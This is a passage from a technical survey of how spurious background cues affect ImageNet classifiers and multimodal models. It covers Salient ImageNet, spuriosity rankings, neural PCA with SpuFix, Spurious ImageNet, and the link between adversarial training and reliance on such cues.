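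Singla and colleagues approximated the objective in two ways. One adds noise outside the core mask in a random half of the training batches, since networks that always saw the noise overfitted to it. The other, *saliency regularization*, adds no noise and instead penalizes the gradient of the loss outside the mask:

$$\|(1-c)\odot\nabla_x L\|^2$$

They trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch, four times for each method:

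| Training | No noise | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.4% | 52.0% | 12.1% |
| Noise outside the mask | 73.7% | 59.2% | 11.5% |
| Saliency regularization | 75.1% | 54.4% | 12.4% |
| Both | 75.0% | 63.9% | 9.0% |

The combination raised core accuracy by 11.8 points without reducing ordinary accuracy. However, the test adds the same kind of noise as the training did, to mostly the same regions. A network could do better on it by learning to ignore noise outside the object, while still relying on noise-free water or fingers. The result for saliency regularization is more informative because that method adds no noise during training, and alone it raised core accuracy by only 2.4 points. Singla and colleagues present the results as preliminary, and they did not test the networks on natural photographs without the usual cue.

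Singla and colleagues also examined how often spurious features do harm in the robust ResNet-50 that supplied the masks. For each of 324 classes with both kinds of feature, they compared photographs the network wrongly assigned to the class with those it assigned correctly. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned photographs had stronger spurious features and weaker core features. For example, the network mistook a fireboat under a cloudy sky for an airship. In 17 classes the pattern was reversed, and the spurious features pointed to the right answer when the core features did not. They therefore advise against removing every spurious feature without considering the class.

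### Sorting photographs by their cues

In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022) measure reliance on spurious features without altering any photographs. They use photographs in which the spurious feature is already absent, such as those of otters out of the water. They object to adding noise because it makes images unlike those a network normally sees, the results change too much with the noise level, and networks trained on noisy images have an unfair advantage.

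For every image, they measured how far each spurious feature of its class lies above or below the class average, and took the mean. If S(c) is the set of spurious features for class c, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of a feature over that class, then

$$\text{spuriosity}(x)=\frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{i\in S(c)}\frac{R(x)_i-\mu_{i,c}}{s_{i,c}}$$

Suppose a class has two spurious features, and a photograph scores two standard deviations above the mean on one and one standard deviation below the mean on the other. Its *spuriosity* is the average of these values, (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Sorting otter photographs by spuriosity puts those with rippling water at one end and those of otters on land at the other. The sorting requires only one pass of the images through the robust network.

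The *spurious gap* is the inspected network's accuracy on the ten validation images with the highest spuriosity in each class, minus its accuracy on the ten with the lowest. Moayeri and colleagues tested 89 networks on the 357 classes with a spurious feature, and all were less accurate without the spurious cues, by 10 to 30 points. The gap varied about three times as much between classes as between networks, and the correlation across classes between two networks' gaps averaged 0.69. They conclude that reliance on spurious features depends much more on the training data than on the kind of network.

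That is plausible, but the images at the two ends differ in more than the cue. An otter on land may also be smaller in the picture, partly hidden or in an unusual pose, which would make it harder for any network to classify. The gap is a correlation, like Barlow's rules, whereas the noise test at least changes one region and leaves the rest alone. The two methods have opposite weaknesses, so a cue that both flag deserves more attention than one that only one flags.

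In 15.7 per cent of the classes, networks did better without the spurious cue. The extreme case is "car wheel", where accuracy was 54.2 points lower on photographs with high spuriosity. The spurious feature here is the body of the car, which is core for ImageNet's car classes, so a photograph that shows the whole car gets labelled as a car. Moayeri and colleagues found that 63.8 per cent of the spurious features are core for some other class. Many of the photographs that produce these negative gaps contain several objects or have the wrong label, so the ranking is useful for finding errors in the dataset.

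Moayeri and colleagues also used the rankings to reduce the gap. They retrained only the final layer of each of five trained networks, using the 100 training images with the lowest spuriosity in each of the 357 classes, and stopped once the gap fell below 5 points. This reduced the gap by 10 to 20 points and lowered validation accuracy by 1 to 3. Retraining on 100 random images per class did not close the gap. The procedure takes minutes on one graphics card. It leaves the representation unchanged, so the final layer can still use the cue but gives it less weight.

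### New datasets and finer questions

Until then, the method needed a robust network trained on the dataset being studied, which takes a lot of computation and is often impossible with little data. Moayeri and colleagues showed that one can keep the representation of the robust ImageNet network and fit only a new final layer. They tried this on Waterbirds, a standard test in which the background usually matches the type of bird, and found features that responded only to the background. On photographs of faces sorted by gender, they found a feature that responded to suits and ties.

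In a task that involved telling blond hair from brown, some features were active on faces instead of hair. The photographs that activated these features most appeared to show people of one race, and those that activated them least appeared to show people of another. Singla and Feizi expected to miss this kind of cue. The heatmap alone showed only a face, and the researchers saw the cue when they put the two groups of photographs side by side.

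They addressed another weakness of heatmaps by altering the marked region to remove one property at a time. Turning it grey removes colour, blurring it removes texture, and cutting it into squares and rotating them at random breaks up the shape. In one photograph of a bookcase, rotating the squares on the books changed the prediction to "tobacco shop", so the shape of the books mattered. Over all 5,000 pairs, the losses of a ResNet-50 and of a small DeiT transformer correlated at 0.72, although rotating the squares often barely affected the transformer.

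### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the dataset, mostly to check other methods. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) proposes a score based on discarding parts of a transformer's input. The paper compares this score with the ratio of the loss from disturbing the non-core region to the loss from disturbing the core region. A ratio above 1 suggests reliance on spurious features. The comparison covers only a subset of ImageNet, because not every image has both masks.

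Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, used the class-feature pairs as candidate cues, but located the cues with newer segmentation tools instead of the original masks. They studied regions that raise a class's score when little else is visible and lower it when most of the object is visible. They found 354 such regions for a ResNet-50 and 108 for a ViT-B/16 transformer. They had selected for this behaviour, so the counts don't measure how common it is.

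In a photograph of a stove, the logit for "stove" was 9.0 with most of the surrounding image but not the fire, and adding the fire lowered it to 7.8. The Shapley value, a popular measure that averages a region's contribution over many partly masked versions of the image, still gave the fire a large positive score of 3.60. The least core, an alternative that Nagarajan and colleagues favour, gave it 0.85.

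A cue can therefore help or hurt the same class depending on how much of the object is visible, and a single drop in accuracy cannot capture both effects. The noise test and the spurious gap also use photographs labeled with the class in question, so neither can test whether the cue alone would produce the prediction without the object.

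## Spurious ImageNet and the test with the object absent

Showing a network photographs of a cue without the object directly tests whether the cue can produce a prediction by itself. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) collected such photographs for 100 ImageNet classes. They used a robust network to find the cues and search for the photographs, then tested dozens of standard networks on them.

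### Cues that trigger a class alone

Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature *harmful* if it is enough to make a classifier predict the class when the object is absent. For example, a bird feeder is a harmful feature if it makes a network predict "hummingbird" for photographs with no hummingbird in them. If the feeder only makes the network more confident about a hummingbird in plain view, it is harmless by this definition, and people use context in the same way.

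Harmful features cause two kinds of mistake. In a *spurious class extension*, the network applies a label to images outside the class, such as calling an empty feeder a hummingbird. ImageNet has no class for feeders, so this mistake need not lower test accuracy and can easily go unnoticed until someone deploys the network. A *spurious shared feature* occurs in two classes but more often in one, and the network assigns images of the other class to that one. For example, water jets appear in training photographs of both fountains and fireboats, but more often with fireboats, so networks call many fountains "fireboat", which lowers test accuracy.

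### Splitting a class's score by neural PCA

A feeder is visible in about 15 per cent of the training photographs of hummingbirds, and part of one in another 15 per cent. To find such subgroups, Neuhaus and colleagues apply principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, to one class at a time. They call this *neural PCA*:

1. Multiply each neural feature by its final-layer weight for the class, which gives the vector ψ(x) = w_k ⊙ R(x). Its entries add up to the logit, apart from the bias term.
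2. Subtract the average ψ̄ over the class's training images.
3. Find the directions v₁, v₂, … in which these vectors vary most. All the directions are at right angles to one another.
4. Compute how much each direction contributes to the logit of a given image.

With **1** for a vector of ones, the contribution of direction l is

$$\alpha_l(x)=(\mathbf 1\cdot v_l)\;\big(v_l\cdot(\psi(x)-\bar\psi)\big)$$

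The second factor measures how far the image lies from the class average along v_l, and the first is the amount that one unit in that direction adds to the logit. The whole logit is then

$$\text{logit}_k(x)=\sum_l \alpha_l(x)+\mathbf 1\cdot\bar\psi+b_k$$

where the last two terms are the same for every image.

Take a network with only two neural features. Suppose the class average is ψ̄ = (3, 1), the directions are v₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and v₂ = (0.8, −0.6), and an image has ψ = (5, 2). The image differs from the average by (2, 1), so

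$$\alpha_1=1.4\times2.0=2.8,\qquad \alpha_2=0.2\times1.0=0.2$$

The two contributions add up to 3, which is how far the image's logit exceeds the logit of the average. A direction can also show a lot of variation and contribute nothing if its entries add up to zero.

α measures the difference from the class average, so it is positive when a photograph shows more of the cue than usual and negative when it shows less. If a cue were equally strong in every training photograph, it would be part of that average, and neural PCA could not find it. Real cues vary more than that, and the method did find a spurious feature for "puck", even though the training photographs mostly show ice hockey players and the puck is tiny.

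### Pictures that start from grey

To see what a component stands for, Neuhaus and colleagues start from a plain grey image g and search for the change that raises α_l most:

$$z_l=g+\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le 30}\alpha_l(g+\delta)$$

They take 200 steps with a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The cap of 30 has an effect, unlike the caps in most of the earlier searches, and they chose it to avoid exaggerated pictures. For "hummingbird", the picture of the feeder component reached α = 9.7, compared with 7.5 for the training photograph with the strongest response, so the component was not far outside its usual range. For "racket", the gap was much larger, 17.8 against 7.5.

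A search that starts from a photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder can only strengthen what is already in the photograph. Starting from a grey image tests whether the network produces the cue unaided, and whether it also produces the object. The image generated this way for the hummingbird class shows a feeder but no bird, and the robust network classifies it as "hummingbird" with a confidence that rounds to 1.00.

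This step requires a robust network, because the same search on a standard one would produce noise. Neuhaus and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained to resist changes measured in several norms. They say that the components and the photographs that activate them most would in principle be enough to identify spurious features, and that the generated images mainly help in judging which of those features are harmful.

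The pictures also determine which components a person sees. For each class, the program makes pictures of the 128 components with the most variation and keeps the ten whose pictures get the highest confidence for that class. The search raises only α_l, one part of the logit, so high confidence suggests that this one component can be enough for the model to predict the class.

A machine-learning researcher then looked at the ten pictures for each class, along with the five training photographs that activated each component most and heatmaps for all of them. The researcher marked a component as spurious if it met three conditions:

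- The picture mainly shows something that is not part of the class object.
- The five photographs consistently show the same thing.
- The heatmaps lie mostly off the object.

This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet, and turned up 337 components. A second person checked these and removed the ones they disagreed with, leaving 322 spurious features in 230 classes. The check could remove false positives but could not recover features the first person had missed, and at 4.5 seconds per component, they may have missed a fair number.

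### Bird feeders without birds

Pictures made by optimization only suggest that a cue is harmful, so Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs. They sorted the 9 million images in OpenImages, a public collection, by their α for a spurious component. From the top 625 that the robust network assigned to the class, they kept those that did not show the object and that three standard networks (a ResNeXt-101, an EfficientNet-B5 and a ConvNeXt-B) also assigned to that class.

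For each class they examined this way, between 77 ("hummingbird") and 179 ("freight car") photographs passed. All four networks called graffiti on walls "freight car" and leafy branches "koala". OpenImages has few hummingbird feeders, and many of its photographs for that class show red flowers, so the researchers added photographs of feeders from Flickr. The counts show that standard networks have these faults, but they are not error rates, because the 625 photographs also included some that do contain the object.

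Like the spuriosity rankings, this test uses unaltered photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues add that masking an object requires an accurate outline of it, and that blacking out only the object leaves its shape visible.

The lack of a correct label doesn't fully explain why the networks classify photographs of feeders as "hummingbird". An ImageNet classifier has to choose one of a thousand labels, and none of them is right for a feeder, so "hummingbird" may just be the least bad choice. But the network could have spread its probability over many labels, and its confidence was 0.78 or more in all ten published feeder photographs. Two of the feeder photographs also show bees, and all four networks still chose "hummingbird", even though "bee" is an ImageNet class. The lack of a correct label is a more plausible explanation for the koala photographs, since several of them got a confidence below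 0.5.

### The dataset and its score

*Spurious ImageNet* extends this collection to 100 of the 322 features, one per class, with 75 photographs for each. Two people had to agree that a photograph showed the cue and not the object. Only two of the four networks had to predict the class, a looser rule than before.

To score a network, Neuhaus and colleagues compare these 75 photographs with ImageNet's own test photographs of the class. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen photograph x with the object gets a higher probability for the class than a randomly chosen photograph x′ with only the cue:

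$$\text{AUC}_k=P\big(p_k(x)>p_k(x')\big)$$

Suppose three photographs of hummingbirds get probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two photographs of feeders get 0.5 and 0.1. The hummingbird photograph gets the higher probability in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A network that ignores the cue should score 1, because the feeder photographs contain no hummingbird. The table gives the average over the 100 classes.

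| Network | Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| Robust ResNet-50 of Singla and Feizi | ImageNet | 57.9% | 0.651 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k only | – | 0.931 |

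ConvNeXt-L is a convolutional network and ViT-B is a transformer. ImageNet-21k is a larger dataset with about 21,000 classes, including some objects that act as cues for other classes in the thousand-class ImageNet, such as flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus. A network trained on ImageNet-21k can therefore label a flag without a flagpole correctly instead of being forced to choose a wrong class. The ViT-B that was later fine-tuned on the thousand classes can no longer give that label, but it still scores 0.917, much better than the ViT-B trained without ImageNet-21k. The earlier training seems to have taught it to tell the cue from the object, and fine-tuning seems to have undone only a little of this.

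Since every network trained only on ImageNet did fairly badly, Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that spurious features come mainly from the training set. Pretraining on other large collections, including the two billion captioned images of LAION-2B, gave no better scores than pretraining on ImageNet-21k.

A high AUC can hide a serious fault, because it depends only on the order of the probabilities. The fine-tuned ConvNeXt-L has an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", where the cue is handwriting, yet it classified more than 70 per cent of the photographs of handwriting as quills. The AUC is high only because the network gave real quills even higher probabilities. Measuring how often a network goes wrong therefore also requires counting its misclassifications.

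The average also hides large differences between classes. The robust ResNet-50 scored 0.246 for "Band Aid", 0.279 for "flagpole" and 0.332 for "bookshop". An AUC below 0.5 means the network usually gave a higher probability to photographs without the object than to photographs with it.

### A test set that one network helped to choose

The robust network's AUC of 0.630 may be too low compared with networks that had no part in selecting the photographs, because two selection steps favoured photographs that fool it. People looked at the photographs in an order determined by the network's own α, which is part of its logit for the class. It was also one of the four networks whose predictions decided which photographs could enter the dataset. The other three, all standard networks, have a smaller disadvantage because their scores did not affect the ranking.

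Selection cannot fully explain the poor scores. The robust ResNet-50 of Singla and Feizi was not used in the ranking or filtering, and it scored almost as badly, at 0.651. The researchers also gathered ten photographs each of bird feeders, canalside buildings and US flags, without using any network to choose them. Their robust network classified six of the feeders as hummingbirds, eight of the buildings as gondolas and seven of the flags as flagpoles.

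These results show that the robust network has the faults. It is harder to say how much worse it is than a standard network, partly because a network with 57.4 per cent accuracy also gives lower probabilities to photographs that do show the object.

### Removing the cue's contribution

Because neural PCA writes the logit as a sum, one can delete the part that comes from a spurious component. Neuhaus and colleagues call this repair *SpuFix*. If S_k is the set of spurious components for class k, the new logit is

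$$\text{logit}_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x)=\text{logit}_k(x)-\sum_{l\in S_k}\max\{\alpha_l(x),\,0\}$$

The repair removes only positive contributions, because negative ones have a different meaning. It requires no retraining or further image labeling.

One of the published feeder photographs got a confidence of 0.94 for "hummingbird", with α = 5.7 for the feeder component. Subtracting 5.7 from the logit multiplies the odds by e^(−5.7). If the other logits stay the same, and no other spurious component contributes, the new confidence is

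$$\frac{0.94\,e^{-5.7}}{0.94\,e^{-5.7}+0.06}\approx0.05$$

By the same calculation, the network's confidence for a training photograph of a real hummingbird with α = 1.7 would fall only from 0.93 to about 0.71, and the network would still give the right answer.

SpuFix raised the robust network's mean AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its accuracy from 57.4 to 56.8 per cent. Neuhaus and colleagues consider the lost accuracy a good sign, because several new errors are on photographs that the network had classified correctly for the wrong reason. In test photographs of "puck" and "balance beam", for example, cropping often removes the object.

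Part of the gain in AUC is by construction, since the repair subtracts the same α that was used to rank the photographs. The 30 photographs chosen without any network are a fairer test. The robust network assigned 21 of them to the wrong class in question before the repair and 7 after it. Its mean probability for "flagpole" on the photographs of flags fell from 0.70 to 0.05. The new answers weren't much better. The network labeled five of the seven flags "parachute", because it had no label for a flag.

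Neuhaus and colleagues also transferred the repair to standard networks. The other network has its own weighted features ψ̃, and somewhere among them there may be a direction that corresponds to the feeder. They look for the direction b of length 1 along which ψ̃ varies most closely with the robust network's α over the class's training images I_k. The solution is a weighted sum, rescaled to length 1:

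$$b_l\;\propto\;\sum_{x\in I_k}\big(\tilde\psi(x)-\bar{\tilde\psi}\big)\,\alpha_l(x)$$

Photographs with more feeder than average move b towards their features, and those with less move it away. When a class has several spurious components, their directions may overlap in the new network, so the program first uses least squares to divide the image's features among them, then subtracts each positive contribution as before.

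| Network | Mean AUC before | Mean AUC after | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.630 | 0.763 | 36% |
| ConvNeXt-L (ImageNet) | 0.803 | 0.819 | 8% |
| VOLO-D5 (ImageNet) | 0.882 | 0.907 | 21% |
| ViT-B (ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet) | 0.917 | 0.925 | 10% |

The shortfall here is the distance from a perfect score of 1. The transfer improved every network tested that had a final layer for the thousand ImageNet classes, and it changed the accuracy of the three standard networks in the table by at most 0.1 points. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore recommend it for any ImageNet model. The advice is reasonable because the transfer has almost no drawbacks, but most of the problem remains. For a standard network, the direction b is only the best match to a feature from another network, and the standard network may also recognize feeders in ways that b does not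 capture.

### Components compared with single neurons

With the single neurons of Salient ImageNet, Singla and colleagues had found 630 spurious features in 357 classes, compared with 322 in 230 for neural PCA. The counts are hard to compare because the two groups used different networks, looked at different numbers of candidates and did not mean the same thing by a spurious feature:

| | Salient ImageNet | Neural PCA |
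|---|---|---|
| Candidates per class | Top 5 neurons | Top 10 components |
| Ranked by | Average contribution to the score | Confidence of the picture, among the 128 components with the most variation |
| Main evidence | Heatmap lies off the object | Picture from grey shows the cue and not the object |
| Decision | Majority of five workers | Agreement of two people |
| Aim | Any spurious feature | Harmful ones |

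Despite the stricter criteria, neural PCA found features that the other method had missed. For 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, including "hummingbird", "freight car" and "koala", Salient ImageNet lists no spurious feature. The robust network of Singla and Feizi had also learned the spurious cues for these three classes, since it too does badly on their photographs.

Ranking neurons by their average contribution helps explain why the feeder was missed. Suppose a cue adds 4 to the score in 15 per cent of a class's photographs and nothing in the rest. Its average contribution is 0.6, so it ranks below a neuron that adds 1 to every photograph. PCA ranks by variance instead, which puts the rare cue above the neuron whose contribution never changes.

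The top neurons for a class also tend to respond to similar images. For a fair comparison, Neuhaus and colleagues computed neural PCA on Singla and Feizi's own network and took the top five components. For "hummingbird", the top five neurons all picked out similar photographs, but one component picked out the feeder. For "badger", three of the five neurons had the same five top photographs. For "groom", four neurons responded to much the same thing, and the workers had marked three of them as spurious and one as core. The components separated the bride, the ceiling lights and the trees.

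Neural PCA components sometimes overlap too, though much less often than neurons do. The worst class was "lumbermill", where two pairs of components showed nearly the same logs and planks. Mathematical independence also does not guarantee that each component has one meaning. The feeder is spread over two components, one for whole feeders and one for parts of them.

Salient ImageNet's longer list is still useful because a cue that never triggers a class alone can decide a close call, and the stricter method excludes such cues by design. But for someone with limited time, a confirmed harmful feature is a better place to start, because a photograph of graffiti labeled "freight car" is clear evidence of an error.

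### The same photographs shown to multimodal models

Later researchers have tried to make harder images and to test other kinds of model. *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (2024) describes how to generate pictures of a cue without its object. For "koala", "gondola", "freight car" and every other class tested except "flagpole", the generated pictures fooled four classifiers more than the photographs in Spurious ImageNet did. But generated pictures lack the main advantage of Spurious ImageNet, which is that its images are real photographs. A network may misclassify a generated picture because it is unusual in some other way.

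*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested multimodal language models, which take both images and text, on the original photographs. The models had to answer yes or no when asked whether the object was in the image. The objection about forced choice does not apply, because they could answer "no" when there was no hummingbird. The table gives the share of wrong "yes" answers, with randomly chosen ImageNet photographs for comparison.

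| Model | Photographs with the cue | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 9.5% | 1.1% |
| Llama-3.2 Vision (11B) | 11.0% | 2.1% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 (7B) | 12.5% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.2% | 0.3% |

The error rates are low, but each model was at least five times as likely to report an absent object when the object's usual cue was present. These photographs had been selected to fool ImageNet classifiers, so cues chosen to fool multimodal models could cause more errors. To find such cues, Hosseini and colleagues asked GPT-4 for objects that often appear with the target and used an object detector to find photographs of them. On the same 100 classes but with other ImageNet photographs, Qwen3.5 (9B), a model from 2026, wrongly reported the target in 18.8 per cent of the images with the strongest cue and 1.9 per cent of those without it. The first figure is somewhat exaggerated because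 the strongest of many cues was chosen on the same images used for scoring.

None of the prompts tested removed the gap between photographs with and without the cue. On Spurious ImageNet, warning Qwen2-VL about misleading backgrounds raised its rate of false answers from 9.5 to 16.4 per cent. Asking it to describe the image first lowered the rate to 4.0 per cent, but on another dataset the same request made it miss more objects that were present.

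*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), by three of the four people behind Spurious ImageNet, extends the object-absent test to multimodal models. It does not use a robust network; a diffusion model supplies the prior that adversarial training supplied in the earlier work. The method optimizes the diffusion model's inputs until it generates an image in which the multimodal model reports an object that an object detector does not find. It then searches billions of web images for real photographs that resemble the generated image and have the same effect.

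The search covered 380 kinds of object, including the 100 from Spurious ImageNet, and found more than 950,000 images in 19,000 groups for three models. Some of the cues would have been hard to predict. One model classified cartoon frogs as a dam, and another classified strings of beads as a leopard. People checked a sample of the images and found that the object was absent from most of them, though 5.2 per cent did contain it and 7.8 per cent were unclear.

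Augustin and colleagues also built a smaller benchmark, DASH-B, from manually checked images that had fooled two further models. GPT-4o-mini correctly reported the object's absence in 76.7 per cent of these images, and PaliGemma 2 (3B) in 40.9 per cent. Fine-tuning the original PaliGemma on other images from the search raised its accuracy on the benchmark from 56.4 to 68.0 per cent, but slightly reduced its performance on captioning and general questions about images.

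## Whether robust and standard networks share the same faults

Barlow, Salient ImageNet and Spurious ImageNet all use a robust network to find candidate cues, usually to debug a standard network. This helps only if the standard network has learned the same cues. Using the robust network to judge how serious a cue is also requires both networks to rely on that cue to a similar degree, and there is good evidence that they often don't.

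### Noise on the object and noise on the background

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues came across the difference while comparing many kinds of network in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022). They built RIVAL10, a set of 26,484 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes such as "bird", "ship" and "truck". Paid workers outlined the object in each photograph, along with any of 18 attributes they could see, such as wheels or floppy ears. These outlines are more precise than Salient ImageNet's masks.

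The researchers added noise to either the object (the foreground) or the background at seven strengths and measured accuracy at each. The *relative foreground sensitivity* (RFS) is the accuracy with noise on the background minus the accuracy with noise on the object, divided by the largest gap possible given their average. A negative value means that noise on the background lowers accuracy more. Singla and colleagues adapted relative core sensitivity from RFS and kept its formula.

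The researchers kept each network's representation and fitted a new final layer for the ten classes, so that all the networks did the same task. The standard ResNet-50 then classified 99.1 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, and the robust one (ε = 3) 93.8 per cent. Robust ResNets had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) of any group, much lower than that of standard ResNets. The trends were nearly identical when the foreground and background received the same total amount of noise, so the size of the background doesn't explain them. Robust ResNets were also among the networks that lost the most accuracy when the researchers painted the background grey. On Salient ImageNet-1M, the two kinds of ResNet differed more modestly in relative core sensitivity.

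Saliency maps did not show the difference. Moayeri and colleagues measured how much the maps from GradCAM, a popular saliency method, overlapped with the outlined objects. The average overlap was similar across networks whose RFS differed widely, so someone who compared only the maps of a robust and a standard network could easily conclude that the two rely on the background equally.

### Why resisting an attack can favour spurious features

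The result was surprising because earlier researchers had blamed vulnerability to attack on spurious features, which suggested that adversarial training might reduce reliance on them. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) explains the result with linear regression.

The inputs X follow a normal distribution, and the quantity to predict is Y = ⟨X, θ*⟩ + W, where W is noise. The true weights θ* are zero for every spurious feature. Spurious features are correlated with core ones but add nothing once the core features are known. Adversarial training looks for the weights θ with the smallest squared error under attack:

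$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\big(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2\right]$$

For fixed weights, the attacker can move the prediction by at most ε‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and will always move it away from the right answer. An error of size |e| therefore becomes |e| + ε‖θ‖_q. The error e is normally distributed with some variance σ_θ², so its average size is √(2/π)·σ_θ. Squaring and averaging gives

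$$L(\theta)=\sigma_\theta^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\,\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2$$

So the model has to keep both its ordinary error σ_θ and the norm ‖θ‖_q small. What that norm measures depends on the attack:

- An ℓ1 attacker does best by spending the whole budget on the feature with the largest weight, so ‖θ‖_q is that largest weight.
- Under an ℓ2 attack, it is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.
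- An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by ε at once, so it is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

This example has one core feature x₁ and one spurious feature x₂, each with variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. In it, Y = x₁ + W, where W has a standard deviation of 0.1, and ε = 0.5. The table compares a model that uses only the core feature with one that moves some of the weight to the spurious feature. In the last row, the spurious feature has three times the scale, so a weight of 0.1 has the same effect as a weight of 0.3 at the original scale.

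| Weights on (x₁, x₂) | No attack | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.010 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.340 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.028 | 0.244 | 0.275 | 0.412 |
| (0.7, 0.1), with x₂ tripled | 0.028 | 0.244 | 0.247 | 0.295 |

For the middle row, σ_θ² is 0.028 and the ℓ2 norm is √0.58 ≈ 0.762, so the loss under an ℓ2 attack is 0.028 + 2 × 0.798 × 0.5 × 0.762 × 0.167 + 0.25 × 0.58 ≈ 0.275. Using the spurious feature nearly triples the error without an attack but lowers the error under an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack. Shrinking the core weight alone helps much less, since the best model that uses only x₁ still has a loss of 0.322.

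An attacked model does best with a weight slightly below 1 on x₁, because a smaller weight reduces the attack's effect. This leaves part of Y unpredicted, and x₂ can help predict it. Under an ℓ1 attack, putting weight on x₂ doesn't increase the attack's effect until that weight exceeds the weight on x₁. Under an ℓ2 attack, a small weight on x₂ adds almost nothing to the effect, because its square is tiny. Moayeri and colleagues describe this as a game in which a model that uses more features forces the attacker to spread its budget over all of them.

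An ℓ∞ attacker can perturb every feature by the full allowed amount at once. Weight on x₂ therefore makes the model as vulnerable as the same weight on x₁, which is the better predictor, so the model gives x₂ no weight unless x₂ has a larger scale. In this two-feature case, the model uses x₂ when its scale relative to x₁, multiplied by the correlation, exceeds 1. Tripling x₂ brings this product to 2.7, well above the threshold.

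If the correlation breaks after training, so that x₂ is unrelated to x₁, the ordinary error of the weights (0.7, 0.3) rises from 0.028 to 0.19, while that of (1, 0) stays at 0.01. Moayeri and colleagues simulated such shifts with two core and three spurious features. The adversarially trained model that could use all five features was consistently more vulnerable to these shifts than one restricted to the core features.

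They acknowledge that the theory treats core and spurious features as separate inputs, which suits a background but not an object's colour, and that it ignores the effects of limited training data. The theory explains why adversarial training might increase reliance on spurious features, but it explains little about how much standard networks rely on them in the first place. Ordinary regression in this model gives spurious features a weight of exactly zero, whereas standard ImageNet classifiers clearly use many.

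### Twenty robust networks on five benchmarks

To test the prediction, Moayeri and colleagues compared 20 adversarially trained networks with standard ones of the same architecture. Other researchers had trained the 20 networks on ImageNet, using five ℓ2 budgets (0.25 to 5) and five ℓ∞ budgets (0.5/255 to 8/255) for each of two architectures, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50.

| Benchmark | Measure | Ten ℓ2 networks | Ten ℓ∞ networks |
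|---|---|---|---|
| RIVAL10 | Relative foreground sensitivity | Falls as the budget grows | Falls |
| Salient ImageNet-1M | Relative core sensitivity | Falls as the budget grows | No such fall |
| ImageNet-9 | Accuracy lost when backgrounds stop matching | Larger loss than standard in 9 | Larger in 5 |
| Waterbirds | Accuracy lost when backgrounds stop matching | Larger in 10 | Larger in 6 |
| ObjectNet | Accuracy relative to ImageNet accuracy | Lower than standard | Lower than standard |

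ImageNet-9 groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine. One version of its test set places each object on a background from another photograph of the same class, and another uses a random background. The difference in accuracy between the two is the *background gap*. Random backgrounds reduced accuracy by 18.9 per cent for the ResNet-50 with the largest ℓ2 budget and by 9.7 per cent for the standard ResNet-50.

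For Waterbirds, the researchers fitted a new final layer on training images in which 95 per cent of the birds had the usual background. They then compared accuracy on birds with the usual background with accuracy on birds with the opposite one.

ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects that workers took in their own homes. Robust networks are less accurate on ImageNet, so the researchers compared ratios. The robust networks' accuracy on ObjectNet fell further than their lower ImageNet accuracy would predict. The ratio stayed about the same on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other damage to the whole picture and so leaves the background cue in place. ImageNet-C is a useful control, but ObjectNet also shows objects at odd angles, so unfamiliar views may cause some of the extra loss.

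The evidence for ℓ2 training is consistent across all five benchmarks. The ten networks share two architectures and one training set, so they aren't independent experiments, but the gaps also grew almost steadily with the budget. Five other architectures with ε = 3 gave the same overall result. The evidence for ℓ∞ training is weak, because five or six larger gaps out of ten is about what chance would give. In a Wide ResNet-50, some ℓ∞ budgets seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds, which the theory does not explain.

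Moayeri and colleagues suggest that ℓ∞ training had no clear effect on Salient ImageNet-1M because spurious features have a smaller scale when there are 1,000 classes. A smaller change to the background is then enough to make it resemble the background of a wrong class. This explanation fits the theory, but they did not measure the scale of any feature in these photographs.

Another experiment supports the idea that a visible cue can be hard to attack. The researchers tinted CIFAR-10 images, mostly red for five classes and mostly green for the other five, and trained standard networks on them. A more reliable tint made the networks more accurate, and the gain was up to four times as large under attack as without one. The test images kept the tint, so this does not contradict the losses on benchmarks where the cue no longer predicts the class.

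### What carries over to a standard network

The linear example shows how debugging one network by inspecting another can go wrong. The adversarially trained regression puts weight on x₂, so someone inspecting it would report a spurious feature. The correlation is in the data, but a regression trained normally on the same data doesn't use x₂.

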